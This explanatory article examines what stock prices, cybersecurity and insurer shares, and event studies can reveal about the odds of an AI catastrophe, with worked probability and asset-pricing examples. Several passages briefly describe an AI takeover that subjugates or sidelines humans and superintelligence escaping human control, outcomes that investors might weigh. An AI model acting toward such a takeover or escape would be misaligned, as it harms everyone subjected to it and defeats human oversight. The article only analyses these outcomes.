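# What share prices can and cannot say about the risk of an AI catastrophe

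## Why people look to share prices for the risk of an AI catastrophe

People now often use share prices to judge warnings that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a disaster. The argument, which comes from economics, is that investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so if a disaster were at all likely, they ought to be paying less for shares already. In September 2026, share prices seemed very inconsistent with the warnings. Some researchers at leading AI companies publicly put the odds that AI would kill everyone above 10%, while American share indices were within a few percent of their record highs.

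### The odds and the indices in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. In a post that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduced, he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wrote that its builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, but he worries about a later system that emerges once AI is improving AI. Coxon made much the same distinction on CNN, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits,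 Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said today's models might break into computer systems and damage infrastructure, but they aren't intelligent enough to cause extinction.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed similar figures that other well-known people had given earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. Elon Musk's figure was as much as 20%, and that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was 25%. These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years. Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people survive. Axios gave no deadline for Hinton's, Musk's or Amodei's figure.

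Many people doubted that such odds meant much. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objected that AI researchers were putting probabilities on events for which they had no framework. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what the technology would do anytime soon, though he found the account of thinking inside the labs plausible. Anthropic was also weeks away from selling shares to the public at a value of up to $2 trillion. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quoted the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who suspected that some of the messaging could be marketing. Part of the appeal of a market price is that no single lab employee can set it.

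The market's response was hard to detect. On September 9, the day after Coxon's post, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 0.48% to 7,636.46, around 2% below its record close of August 13. The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026) attributed the fall to oil above $100 a barrel and rising bond yields. Amodei then published an essay on the "serious" risks of AI, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that AI could go "very badly". ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026) found the index up 11% for the year on September 18. Three days later it was within 0.4% of its record, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Ticker* (2026). On October 6 it closed at a new high of 7,818.93, which dpa-AFX's *U.S. Stocks Climb To Record Highs As Treasury Yields Ease* linked to lower yields and strong AI shares.

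In a Financial Times column that Al Bayan ran in Arabic as *كيف ينبغي للمستثمرين التحوط لمواجهة «كارثة الروبوتات»؟* (roughly, "How should investors hedge against the 'robot disaster'?"), Katie Martin challenged readers to find the executives' warnings on a chart of the S&P 500. She did find a fall of more than 3% in South Korea, whose stock market depends heavily on AI. But gold was steady, and US government bonds, which investors normally buy on bad news, stayed near their weakest in decades.

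Investors' usual worry about AI was that AI companies were overpriced, rather than that AI would cause a catastrophe. Rao (2026) reported fears of overpricing in *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*, and also noted that gains for AI firms had outweighed declines among financial, healthcare and consumer companies. The index was therefore calm partly because it averaged these gains and declines.

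### What a share price contains

A share is part ownership of a company and gives its holder a claim on whatever the company has left after paying its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Shareholders get this money as dividends, or when the company buys back shares, or when somebody buys the whole company. If the company fails, lenders get paid first and shareholders usually get nothing, though they can't lose more than they paid. Most of the payments to shareholders lie years ahead, so people who buy a share today base what they pay on a forecast. The share price is the price at which the latest buyer and seller agreed to trade.

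A toy case shows how a danger gets into that price. Suppose a company will make a single payment next year: $100 a share if all goes well, or $40 if hackers cripple it. Leave aside interest and investors' dislike of risk. If investors think the chance of a crippling attack is 10%, the share is worth

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $40 = $94.

If a newspaper now reports that the chance is 10%, the price stays at $94 because it already reflects that chance. Traders call such news "priced in". Only a surprise would move the price. If the newspaper instead convinced investors that the chance was 20%, the share would drop to $88.

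The $6 fall in the second case measures how much investors' belief changed, but not the level it started from. A share price would therefore stay flat on the day of a warning if investors dismissed the danger, but also if they had agreed with the warning for years. By September 2026, for example, an investor who followed the field had already heard Hinton's and Musk's numbers and would have learned little from Hubinger's.

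People expect a share's price to reflect what investors know because investors can make money by trading on anything it leaves out. If a share looks too expensive given the danger, its owners have a reason to sell, and others can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. The selling pushes the price down until the opportunity to profit is gone. The efficient-market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in its classic form in 1970, is the general claim that prices reflect the information available to investors.

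The modest form of the efficient-market hypothesis is that prices are hard to beat, so someone who trades on public information shouldn't expect to earn more than the normal reward for the risk they take. People often take the hypothesis to mean that prices are right, but a price can be badly wrong and still be hard to beat if nobody can reliably tell in which direction it is wrong or when it will correct. On the modest form, a high share index is decent evidence about what investors expect companies to pay out. It's much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would stay under human control, a question fund managers have no special knowledge about.

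The Japan Times' *What the markets really think about AI* (2025) made the case for looking at prices anyway. Markets pool the views of a great many sophisticated people who are risking money on their convictions, and if those people believed that AI might transform the economy, asset prices should reflect it. Tyler Cowen, an economist, had already applied similar reasoning to disaster in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), a post on the blog he writes with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. If the worried are correct, evidence for their view should build up over time and convince at least some investors, and markets should fall at least partly in advance. (Cowen has since challenged the worried to buy investments that would pay off in a crash.)

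It is hard to tell why share prices moved on a particular day. In *The Chips Are Down*, a talk about a day when an index of chipmakers' shares fell by almost 8%, Krugman called trying to explain the market "a mug's game". He then tentatively attributed the fall to new doubts about how much businesses gain from using AI. Shares tied to AI can clearly move a lot in a day, but on Krugman's reading this fall was a response to news about demand for chips.

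### Three kinds of bad outcome

"AI catastrophe" can mean costly but ordinary harm, survivable catastrophe, or extinction. These outcomes differ enormously for a shareholder, and much of the confusion about market prices comes from treating them as one.

**Costly but ordinary harm** means more of what companies already suffer, chiefly hacking and fraud. In Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026), Cowen passed on a partial estimate that costs worldwide would rise by $100 billion a year, or 20%, which implies a starting total of about $500 billion. The increase is less than a tenth of one percent of world output. A typical shareholder would lose little, though the owners of an unlucky firm could lose heavily. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, gave the example of CrowdStrike,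 a cybersecurity company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a flawed software update. Malek said he worries far more about failures of that sort than about the end of humanity.

A stock index may not show harm from AI, because large losses at some companies can be offset in the average. Early in 2026, investors feared that AI would ruin software firms, whose shares fell to a third below their peak of the year before. Yet the S&P 500 was almost exactly where it had ended 2025, according to Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*. That scare was about competition rather than a catastrophe. It also isn't obvious which way AI's effects on share prices should run. The Center, which is part of the University of Chicago, asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI productivity boom would substantially cut the value of firms with many white-collar workers. Weighted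 by confidence, 61% of the answers were "uncertain".

A **survivable catastrophe** is a very large loss after which markets still work and people still honour contracts. Axios's list of what researchers fear includes AI that helps someone design a biological weapon or cripple critical infrastructure. If that caused a terrible pandemic, or weeks without electricity across a continent, shareholders would receive much less than they expected. Some companies would go bankrupt and their shareholders would get nothing. The stock exchange might shut for a while, as New York's did for more than four months after war broke out in 1914. But when it reopened, a share would still be a claim on what was left, and anyone who had bought protection against a crash could collect on it when they badly needed the money. An investor who saw this coming would have good reason to sell shares beforehand, so the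 case for using share prices to judge the risk is strongest for this kind of catastrophe. However, Martin pointed out that since the financial crisis of 2008 investors have come to assume that central banks and governments will step in when risky assets fall, which could make prices a weaker signal of danger.

**Extinction** is the death of all humans, so shareholders would receive nothing. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, asked who would pay for the damage in that case, and pointed out that a lawsuit requires a living defendant. Cash, gold and government bonds would be as useless as shares, so an investor who fears extinction has no better place to put her savings.

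Some outcomes fall between these last two. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* considered an AI takeover in which humans are still alive but subjugated or sidelined. For an investor, that probably belongs with extinction, since no one knows whether shareholders would keep their holdings. One outcome can also lead to another. Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that many of the worst scenarios pass through earlier stages of great worry and damage, while markets are still open. If so, prices could reflect some of the risk of extinction through the smaller disasters before it. Many of the worried people he had debated in 2024 expected the end to come as a complete surprise, in which case investors would have no earlier stages to trade on.

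### Why cybersecurity firms and insurers

A share index reflects the danger from AI along with everything else that affects profits, including what companies earn from AI. People who want a clearer signal therefore look for companies whose value depends directly on how much damage occurs, and two industries come up often.

When companies fear AI-assisted hacking, they spend more on defence. This raises cybersecurity firms' expected earnings and should raise their share prices, which did climb steeply in 2026. Insurers collect premiums now and pay for losses later, and their shareholders own what remains. If hacking turned out worse than the premiums allowed for, those shareholders would bear the difference, at least until the insurer could charge more or stop offering the cover. A growing danger of hacking should therefore raise cybersecurity shares relative to insurers' shares.

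Both signals are imperfect. A security firm can have problems of its own, as CrowdStrike did. An insurer can exclude a danger from its policies, and then it doesn't have to pay claims for it, however likely the danger becomes. Hindustan Times reported that Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, had released a template excluding damage by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and that several big insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude such damage. Both industries also need customers and working courts, so their shares can carry information about ordinary harm and perhaps about a survivable catastrophe, but not about extinction, after which security firms would have no revenue and insurers would pay no claims.

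The same column suggested a less common approach, looking at likely victims. If the sellers of protection trade at a premium, then firms that hackers often target, in health care, finance, telecoms and transport, should trade at a discount. A worried investor might buy credit-default swaps on regional banks, which pay out if a bank fails to repay its debts. The column called such strategies untested, and many things besides hacking affect the price of a regional bank's debt.

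### Two readings of calm prices

Some people who advise investors say they don't try to price extinction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, told Axios that whether a company might end civilization doesn't generally come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue the AI companies could earn. According to Axios, the warnings could also push AI shares up, because if the models are that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. The investor Paul Kedrosky mentioned a fear that could push them down, that talk of doom could prompt the White House to take a stake in an AI company and dilute the other owners. Either effect could move a share price without anyone changing their mind about the odds of extinction.

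The calm in share prices could mean either that the risk is small and investors with money at stake have priced it accordingly, or that share prices cannot reflect the risk even if it is large.

The fund managers Martin spoke to tended to treat the warnings as an odd kind of marketing, with OpenAI and Anthropic competing over whose model was the most dangerous, or as an excuse to buy time while the companies worked out how to make a profit. But she acknowledged that the danger might be real and impossible to hedge. Either way, she noted a practical problem that could keep a manager in shares. A manager who sold them for fear of an AI disaster would usually move the money into government bonds, which were already losing value because of deficits.

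## How to work from a price to a probability, and when it cannot be done

Calm share prices could mean that the risk of a catastrophe is small, or only that shares can't reflect it. Telling which is true requires turning a price into a probability. This involves estimating what the share would be worth after a catastrophe and how badly investors would need the money by then, though for extinction even perfect estimates would not be enough.

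### Two possible outcomes

The rule behind the $94 share price in the earlier example, which leaves aside interest and investors' dislike of risk, is

price = (1 − p) × value if all goes well + p × value if it goes badly,

where p is the chance that it goes badly. If both values stay the same and only p changes, the price changes by the change in p times the gap between the two values. Turned around, that gives

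change in p = change in price ÷ (value if it goes badly − value if all goes well).

Suppose a security firm's shares rise from $100 to $110 after a frightening story about AI-assisted hacking. One analyst thinks each share would be worth $100 more with a catastrophe than without one. She divides 10 by 100 and concludes that p, the probability of a catastrophe, rose by 10 percentage points. (For instance, p could have gone from 5% to 15% if the share were worth $95 without a catastrophe and $195 with one.) A colleague expects so much spending on defence after a catastrophe that the share would be worth $500 more, so he gets 10 ÷ 500, a rise of only 2 points. A third analyst thinks a catastrophe would ruin the company's customers and leave the share worth $50 less, so she gets 10 ÷ (−50), which means that p fell by 20 points.

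The last answer is doubtful, because a probability can't fall by 20 points unless it started at 20% or more, and few investors seem to have thought a catastrophe that likely. If 20% is too high, something other than p moved the price, and the obvious candidate is ordinary profit. Suppose the firm signs up new customers and its profits rise by 10% whether or not there is a catastrophe. Both values then rise by 10%, and so does the share price, with no change in p. This problem is especially serious for cybersecurity shares, because a frightening story can raise sales immediately even if no one changes their estimate of p.

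"If it goes badly" also covers many different catastrophes, and the value in the formula is an average over them. If half of them would add $100 to the share's value and the other half would take $100 off, the average gap is zero, and p could rise from 1% to 50% without changing the price. A share is useful for measuring the danger only if the company would gain from nearly all the catastrophes people have in mind, or lose from nearly all of them.

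Estimating the level of p is harder than estimating a change in it, because the analyst also needs to know what the share would be worth if everyone were sure that all would go well. If the price is $100 and the gap is $100, a good-outcome value of $95 implies that p is 5%, while a value of $98 implies 2%. Nobody can observe this value, since the share has never traded without the danger, and two competent analysts can easily disagree about a company's worth by much more than 3%.

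It might seem possible to learn the gap from a smaller disaster that has already happened, by checking how far the share jumped on the day. However, the jump is smaller than the gap, because investors had already priced in some chance of the disaster. Langer and Lemoine (2020), in *What Were the Odds?*, start from the same two-outcome equation and show that

jump = (1 − p) × full effect,

with p the probability just before the event. If investors had put the chance at 60%, the jump would show only 40% of the effect. For the Republican sweep in the American elections of 2016, Langer and Lemoine estimate that p was 12%, so the full effect on share prices was about 15% larger than the visible one. The correction matters much more when investors saw the event coming. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, failed to agree on new production quotas in December 2015 and again in June 2016,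 and the oil price didn't react strongly to either meeting. Yet these turned out to be two of the more important meetings in the study, once it allowed for how far traders had expected the outcome.

Langer and Lemoine estimated the missing probabilities by comparing option prices before and after each event. This method works only for events that have already happened, so it can't give the probability of a future AI catastrophe.

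### How investors' dislike of a bad outcome gets into the number

The formula so far treats a dollar as equally useful in both outcomes, but people value a dollar more when they have less money. A household may pay a lot to insure against a flood it considers very unlikely, because it would be short of money afterwards. *Market-Based Probabilities* (Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, uses this example to explain why the probabilities in asset prices differ from forecasts. Prices depend on both how likely an outcome is and how much people would want money if it happened. Economists call a probability calculated from prices "risk-neutral" because it would match investors' real estimate only if they were indifferent to risk.

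The risk-neutral probability of an outcome is its estimated real probability multiplied by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, then divided by the total for all outcomes so that the probabilities add up to one. An extra dollar is worth less as people spend more, and economists usually describe how fast its value falls with a number called relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 3, the value of an extra dollar is 1 ÷ spending³.

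Suppose investors believe there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would cut their spending by 30%. Set spending in the good outcome at 1, so that an extra dollar there has a value of 1. After the catastrophe spending is 0.7, and an extra dollar has a value of 1 ÷ 0.7³, or about 2.92. The weights are then

good outcome: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

bad outcome: 0.02 × 2.92 = 0.058

and the risk-neutral probability of the catastrophe is 0.058 ÷ (0.98 + 0.058), which is about 5.6%. Anyone who took that figure for the investors' forecast would be overstating it almost threefold.

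To get from 5.6% back to 2%, we need to know both the risk aversion and the fall in spending, and economists don't agree on either. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) assume a risk aversion of 2 when they interpret their results in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. Chen (2026) assumes 4 in a model of AI shares in *Hedging the Singularity*. The table shows the probability that prices would imply under different assumptions if the real estimate were 2%.

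| Fall in spending | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 | Risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 24.6% |

The choice matters a great deal if the catastrophe is severe, as it is in most warnings about AI, and hardly at all if it is mild. The table also shows that the risk-neutral probability implied by prices can change even when investors' own estimate of the odds does not. If investors with a risk aversion of 3 came to expect a catastrophe to cut spending by 50% rather than 30%, the risk-neutral probability would rise from 5.6% to 14%, though they still thought the chance of a catastrophe was 2%.

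Uncertainty about the size of the fall raises the number further. *Disasters in options*, a set of lecture slides by Backus, Chernov and Martin, gives a formula for this case. If the typical fall is 30% but anything from about 15% to 43% is well within the normal range, the 2.92 in the example becomes roughly 3.5. Their 2011 paper, *Disasters implied by equity index options*, describes connecting the risk-neutral odds to the true ones as the main challenge of their work, even though they were studying ordinary economic disasters, for which there is at least a historical record.

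There is also the question of whose spending to use, which is awkward for AI because it could make the world richer and most investors poorer. In Chen's model a "singularity", meaning a sudden leap in what AI can do, raises total spending by 50% but halves the share of it that goes to the typical household. The household ends up spending 25% less, so with a risk aversion of 4 an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to it as before. An economist who used total spending instead would get 0.2, which is sixteen times too low for the people whose trades set the price. (AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper. Chen wrote the preface, which lists several errors in the rest, including a wrong proposition about when households would want to block AI. The household arithmetic is easy to check by hand.)

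Feldman and colleagues recommend that governments use risk-neutral probabilities when weighing up a project such as a flood dam, because these reflect how much people would need the help. That seems reasonable for deciding whether to build a dam, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a flood is, and the dispute about AI is mostly over how likely a catastrophe is.

### Extinction and the zero discount factor

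The general rule for pricing any asset, which covers both the examples above, is

price = expected value of (discount factor × payoff).

The discount factor is the value today of one unit of spending power in a given future situation. It is high in situations where people expect to be poor, which is why the catastrophe in the example was given more weight than its 2% probability. The discount factor rises as catastrophes get worse. With a risk aversion of 3, an extra dollar is worth 1,000 times as much as usual to someone whose spending has fallen by 90%.

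If everyone is dead, though, an extra dollar is worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi therefore set the discount factor to zero after extinction, and note that it could also be zero if everyone had all they wanted. So the weight of a catastrophe in prices climbs steeply with its severity as long as some investors survive, then drops to zero when none do. The usual formulas handle extinction badly. Chen's AI agents recorded spending after extinction as zero, which would make an extra dollar infinitely valuable under those formulas. Chen writes in the preface that it is cleaner to treat spending after extinction as undefined.

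Extinction risk can lower a price even if the discount factor in extinction is zero, because it reduces the probability of outcomes in which the payoff has value. Suppose a claim on a security firm pays out once, in ten years, and would be worth $50 today if extinction were impossible. If investors put the chance of extinction by then at 10%, and nothing else changes, the claim is worth $45. Every other claim due on that date also loses 10% of its value, so a claim on a share index that would have been worth $100 is worth $90. If the chance of extinction rises to 30%, the two claims are worth $35 and $70. At all three probabilities, the security claim is worth half as much as the index claim.

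Writing x for the chance of extinction before the payment date, the ratio of the two prices is

[(1 − x) × security claim's value given survival] ÷ [(1 − x) × index claim's value given survival],

and the (1 − x) cancels. Andrews and Farboodi prove this for any two assets that pay on the same date, whatever the payoffs are. Their result is useful as a test. If the ratio changes, then the cause must be something other than a change in the probability of extinction.

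This makes it hard to read the odds of extinction from cybersecurity shares. Comparing those shares with an index is the natural way to remove the other influences on the stock market, but for payments due on the same date, it removes the effect of extinction too. If security shares beat the index by 10%, investors have changed their minds about futures in which people survive, perhaps about hacking or the firms' sales. Security shares that only keep pace with the index aren't evidence that investors think extinction is unlikely.

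Cowen's argument that the worst scenarios pass through earlier stages of damage partly solves this problem. If news convinced investors that severe hacking and extinction had both become more likely, security shares could gain on the index because of the hacking. But to infer anything about extinction from that gain, someone would need to know how likely severe hacking is to lead to extinction. That probability can't be worked out from the ratio of prices, so the person doing the calculation has to assume it, and people who already disagree about AI will assume very different values.

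The alternative is to look at the fall common to all the claims. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took a similar approach in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. Their main objection to using share prices was that an AI that doesn't share human goals would make stocks worthless along with everything else. They preferred interest rates, and Andrews and Farboodi likewise studied government bonds.

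### What changes when payments are spread over many years

The cancelling works only if both payments are due on the same date. Real shares pay dividends over many years, and some companies' dividends come much later than others'. The risk of extinction lowers the value of later dividends more, because there is more time for extinction to happen before they are paid.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how much more. If there is a constant risk of extinction each year, the chance that people are still around shrinks every year by the same proportion, in the way that a debt grows with compound interest but in reverse. The effect is the same as adding the yearly risk to the rate at which people discount the future. Parents can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children who will enjoy the money, Growiec and Prettner point out, but nobody can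 do that for extinction. Adding the risk to the standard formula for a share whose dividend grows steadily gives, to a close approximation,

price = dividend ÷ (r + h − g),

where r is the yearly return that investors would require if extinction were impossible, h is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the growth rate of the dividend.

If a share trades at 25 times its dividend when h is zero, r − g is 4%. If investors come to believe in an extinction risk of 0.5% a year, the denominator rises to 4.5% and the share drops to about 22 times its dividend, a fall of 11%. For a share at 50 times its dividend, r − g is only 2%. The same risk raises the denominator to 2.5%, and the share drops to 40 times its dividend, a fall of 20%. The more expensive share falls further because about two-thirds of its value comes from dividends more than twenty years away, compared with around 45% for the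 cheaper one.

Comparing expensive shares with cheaper ones can't replace the comparison that failed before, which used security shares, because h appears in the formula only as part of r + h − g. The expensive share does go from twice the price of the other, per dollar of dividend, to 1.8 times. But the cheaper share would also fall by 11% and the expensive one by 20% if investors started to require half a point more return for any reason, or expected dividends to grow half a point more slowly. Share prices alone can't tell these causes apart, and changes of half a point in required returns or expected growth are common.

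News about AI could easily change the risk of extinction, the growth of dividends and the required return all at once. A new AI model that adds half a percentage point to both the risk of extinction and the growth of dividends would leave both share prices unchanged. Faster growth might also raise the required return, since people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now. Chow and colleagues think this alone makes it unclear whether powerful AI should raise or lower share prices. In Chen's model, without a singularity, raising the economy's growth rate from 2% to 3% lowers the price of a typical share from about 9.5 times its dividend to about 7.2 times, because the required return rises by more than growth does.

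Chow and colleagues give two more practical reasons not to rely on share prices. A government might seize the profits of the company that builds such a system, and that company might not be listed on a stock exchange.

Share prices can rise along with the danger. In Chen's model, AI shares are worth more when a singularity is more likely, because they pay well just when the household has become poorer. Suppose the chance of a singularity is 0.5% a year and no singularity would cause extinction. AI shares then trade at 15.5 times their dividends and other shares at 11.1. If the chance doubles to 1% and a fifth of singularities would kill everyone, the risk of extinction rises from zero to 0.2% a year, yet AI shares rise to 20.5 times dividends and other shares to 12.0. The extinction risk does hold prices down, since without it the two figures would have been 26.5 and 13.3, but an investor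 would see only that both groups of shares had risen. The exact figures depend on assumptions that nobody can verify, especially that dividends would jump by 20% or more in a singularity. The example still shows that a rising market is consistent with a rising risk of extinction, even if investors are rational and aware of the risk.

The dividend formula also assumes that the danger goes on forever, but many people who worry about AI expect it to be decided fairly soon. If Hubinger's 10% is spread evenly over the next ten years and the danger then disappears, every future dividend keeps at least 90% of its value, so no share should fall by more than 10%. The share at 25 times its dividend would fall by about 8%, and the one at 50 times by about 9%. The gap between them is less than one percentage point, and the prices of two companies often move apart by more than that in a single day.

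## How to separate the effect of an announcement from a rebound or earnings news

Before turning a price move into a change in probability, an analyst has to know how much of the move came from AI news. A security firm's shares might rise on the day of a frightening announcement because the whole market rose, the firm reported good profits, or the shares were recovering from a fall the month before. Economists try to separate such causes with an event study, which compares price moves around an announcement with the moves expected without it.

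Researchers have studied how share prices react to events since at least 1933, when James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and counted 57 price rises and 26 falls. Later researchers began to subtract the general movement of the market, and by the end of the 1960s they had essentially today's method, according to MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997), a standard guide.

### The procedure

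The analyst first dates the news and chooses an event window, the days over which to measure the share's return. The window usually includes the day after the announcement because companies often release news after the stock market closes.

Next comes an estimate of how the share normally moves. The analyst fits a straight line to the share's daily returns over an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the window:

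normal return = a + b × return on the benchmark.

The benchmark is typically a broad share index. b is the share's sensitivity to that index, so a share with a b of 1.2 tends to fall 1.2% when the index falls 1%. a is the share's average daily drift and is usually close to zero. The data used to estimate a and b must exclude the event window, because otherwise the event would affect the estimate of what is normal.

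For each day in the window,

abnormal return = actual return − normal return,

and the sum of these over the window is the cumulative abnormal return.

The last step is to compare that sum with the share's ordinary variation. The line doesn't fit perfectly even in quiet times, and the standard deviation of the daily errors measures how far off it typically is. Errors partly cancel over several days, so the typical error in the sum grows only with the square root of the number of days. Economists usually call an abnormal return statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 times the typical error, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

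### An invented example with two benchmarks

Suppose a software company's shares fall 9% on the day an AI company announces a new model. The market falls 1% and an index of software shares falls 5%. The share's sensitivity is 1.2 to the market and 1 to the software index, its drift is zero, and its typical daily error is 2.5% on either benchmark. (All these numbers are made up.)

| Benchmark | Normal return | Abnormal return | Abnormal return ÷ 2.5% |
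|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 1.2 × −1% = −1.2% | −7.8% | −3.1 |
| Software index | 1 × −5% = −5% | −4% | −1.6 |

Only the first result is significant. A journalist could cite one calculation to report that the announcement hit the company hard, or another to report that the company had a fairly ordinary day for a software firm.

Which benchmark is better depends on why the other software shares fell. If the announcement frightened investors about software in general, subtracting the software index's fall removes part of the announcement's effect. If software shares fell because interest rates rose, comparing with the market wrongly attributes that fall to the announcement. It's best to report both figures and explain that −7.8% is the fall beyond the market's, while −4% is the fall beyond that of similar companies.

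The second result is also less clear than it looks. A software index would normally track the share more closely than the whole market does, so the typical error should be smaller. If it were 1.9% instead of 2.5%, the −4% would be significant too. And a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the announcement had no effect. MacKinlay calculates that if an event moves a single share by 2%, and the share's typical error is also 2%, the test will detect the effect only 17% of the time. With 20 such firms, the test would detect it 99% of the time, provided their errors were independent.

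The choice of benchmark matters most when markets are turbulent. If a share's true sensitivity to the market is 1.5 and the analyst uses 1.2, the error is only 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market falls 1%, but 1.8 points on a day when it falls 6%. In *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) re-examined the market's response to the news in November 2008, during the financial crisis, that Timothy Geithner would become US Treasury Secretary. Compared with all other listed companies, financial firms connected to Geithner through his schedule gained an extra 2.0% over eleven trading days. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu instead matched the connected firms to shares with similar earlier price movements, the gain shrank to between 0.1% and 0.9%, too little to distinguish from chance. When they compared the connected firms only with other financial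 firms, a gain of 1.2% to 1.8% remained. A similar dispute is likely over any AI announcement that comes during a sharp fall in technology shares.

### When the news reached investors

The official date of an announcement can be the wrong one to use. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but share prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after outside analyses and adoption figures had circulated. A two-day window around the release would have missed most of this movement. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) contrasts this delay with the immediate market reaction to Kimi K3, a later Chinese model.

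An analyst who moves the window to wherever the price moved will always find a reaction. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that software and cybersecurity stocks fell on a Thursday. Other outlets had attributed the fall to Anthropic's disclosure earlier that week of how well its Claude Mythos Preview model finds software vulnerabilities. That may be correct, but investors had already had time to react, and other news could have arrived in the meantime. The explanation would be more convincing if someone could identify new information released that Thursday.

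Leaks cause the opposite problem, because they move the price before the announcement. MacKinlay studied 600 quarterly earnings reports by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. When profits beat forecasts by more than 2.5%, the shares gained an abnormal 0.97% on the day of the report, but they had already gained 1.0% over the previous 20 trading days. Investors seem to have worked out part of the news in advance. But an early gain doesn't prove there was a leak. Shares about to join the S&P 500 also appear to rise beforehand. Some researchers had attributed this to traders buying early, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that the rise disappeared when they used a better benchmark.

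Starting the window earlier captures leaks, but it also lets in more unrelated news and ordinary variation. If the typical daily error is 2.5%, the typical error over ten trading days is 7.9%, so the −7.8% that was striking in one day would be unremarkable over that period.

When several announcements come in one week, there may be no window that isolates just one of them. Suppose an AI lab releases a model on Tuesday, a large security firm reports its profits on Wednesday, and hackers shut down a hospital chain on Thursday. The week's return has at least three possible causes, and a statistical test can't divide it among them. Knowing exactly when the news came out sometimes helps. The news about Geithner leaked at 3 p.m., so the researchers counted only the last hour of trading that day. If the announcements are too close together to separate this way, the analyst should treat them as one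 event or leave the week out.

### Ten firms that fall together

If ten security firms' shares fall at once, that isn't much stronger evidence of an announcement's effect than a fall in one firm's shares, unless the ten fell for separate reasons. Firms in one industry have similar customers and often the same investors, so their shares move together even after the analyst subtracts the market's move.

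Kolari and Pynnönen, in *Event-Study Methodology*, give a formula for how uncertain an average is when firms' abnormal returns are correlated. It implies that n firms contain as much information as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent firms, where ρ is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. If ρ is zero, ten firms count as ten. If ρ is 0.8, they count as 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2.

Suppose the ten firms fall by an average of 4% beyond the benchmark, and each has a typical daily error of 2.5%. If the errors are independent, the average has a typical error of only 0.8%, so the fall is five times what chance would usually produce. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the typical error of the average is 2.3%, and the same fall is no longer statistically significant.

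The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and a high one. Kolari and Pynnönen cite an average of 0.04 for American firms in the same industry, at which ten firms would still provide about as much information as seven independent ones. Companies that sell similar security products, and whose investors are all reacting to the same headline, probably move together much more than that. But even a small correlation causes many false alarms in a large sample. With a correlation of 0.05, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 10% of the time with ten firms and more than 40% of the time with a hundred.

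A simple remedy is to combine the firms into one portfolio and treat it as a single share. The portfolio's past variation already reflects how much the firms move together. Kothari and Warner (2006) recommend this in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, but they warn that announcements often come at uncertain times or create uncertainty themselves. The portfolio's past variation then understates how much it would move by chance on the day of the announcement.

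### Placebo dates, repeated events and exposed firms

Placebo dates are dates without the event, and they show how often a move of the same size occurs anyway. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) shows why they are necessary. It examines three days in 2019, which saw a tentative trade deal between the United States and China, a British parliamentary vote against leaving the European Union without a deal, and a lunar eclipse, which many cultures consider a bad omen. As one might predict, companies that invest heavily did better than others on the two days of good news and worse on the day of the eclipse. All three results were significant at the 5% level on the standard test, but the same test found a significant link between investment and returns on 49% of all trading days that year.

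The standard test goes wrong because news on most days affects heavy investors differently from other companies. Cohn and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for 199 earlier periods and check whether the result for the event day is unusual by comparison. None of the three event days had an unusual result. Of the papers they found in leading finance journals that compared firms' returns around a single event, only 13% had used a test of this kind.

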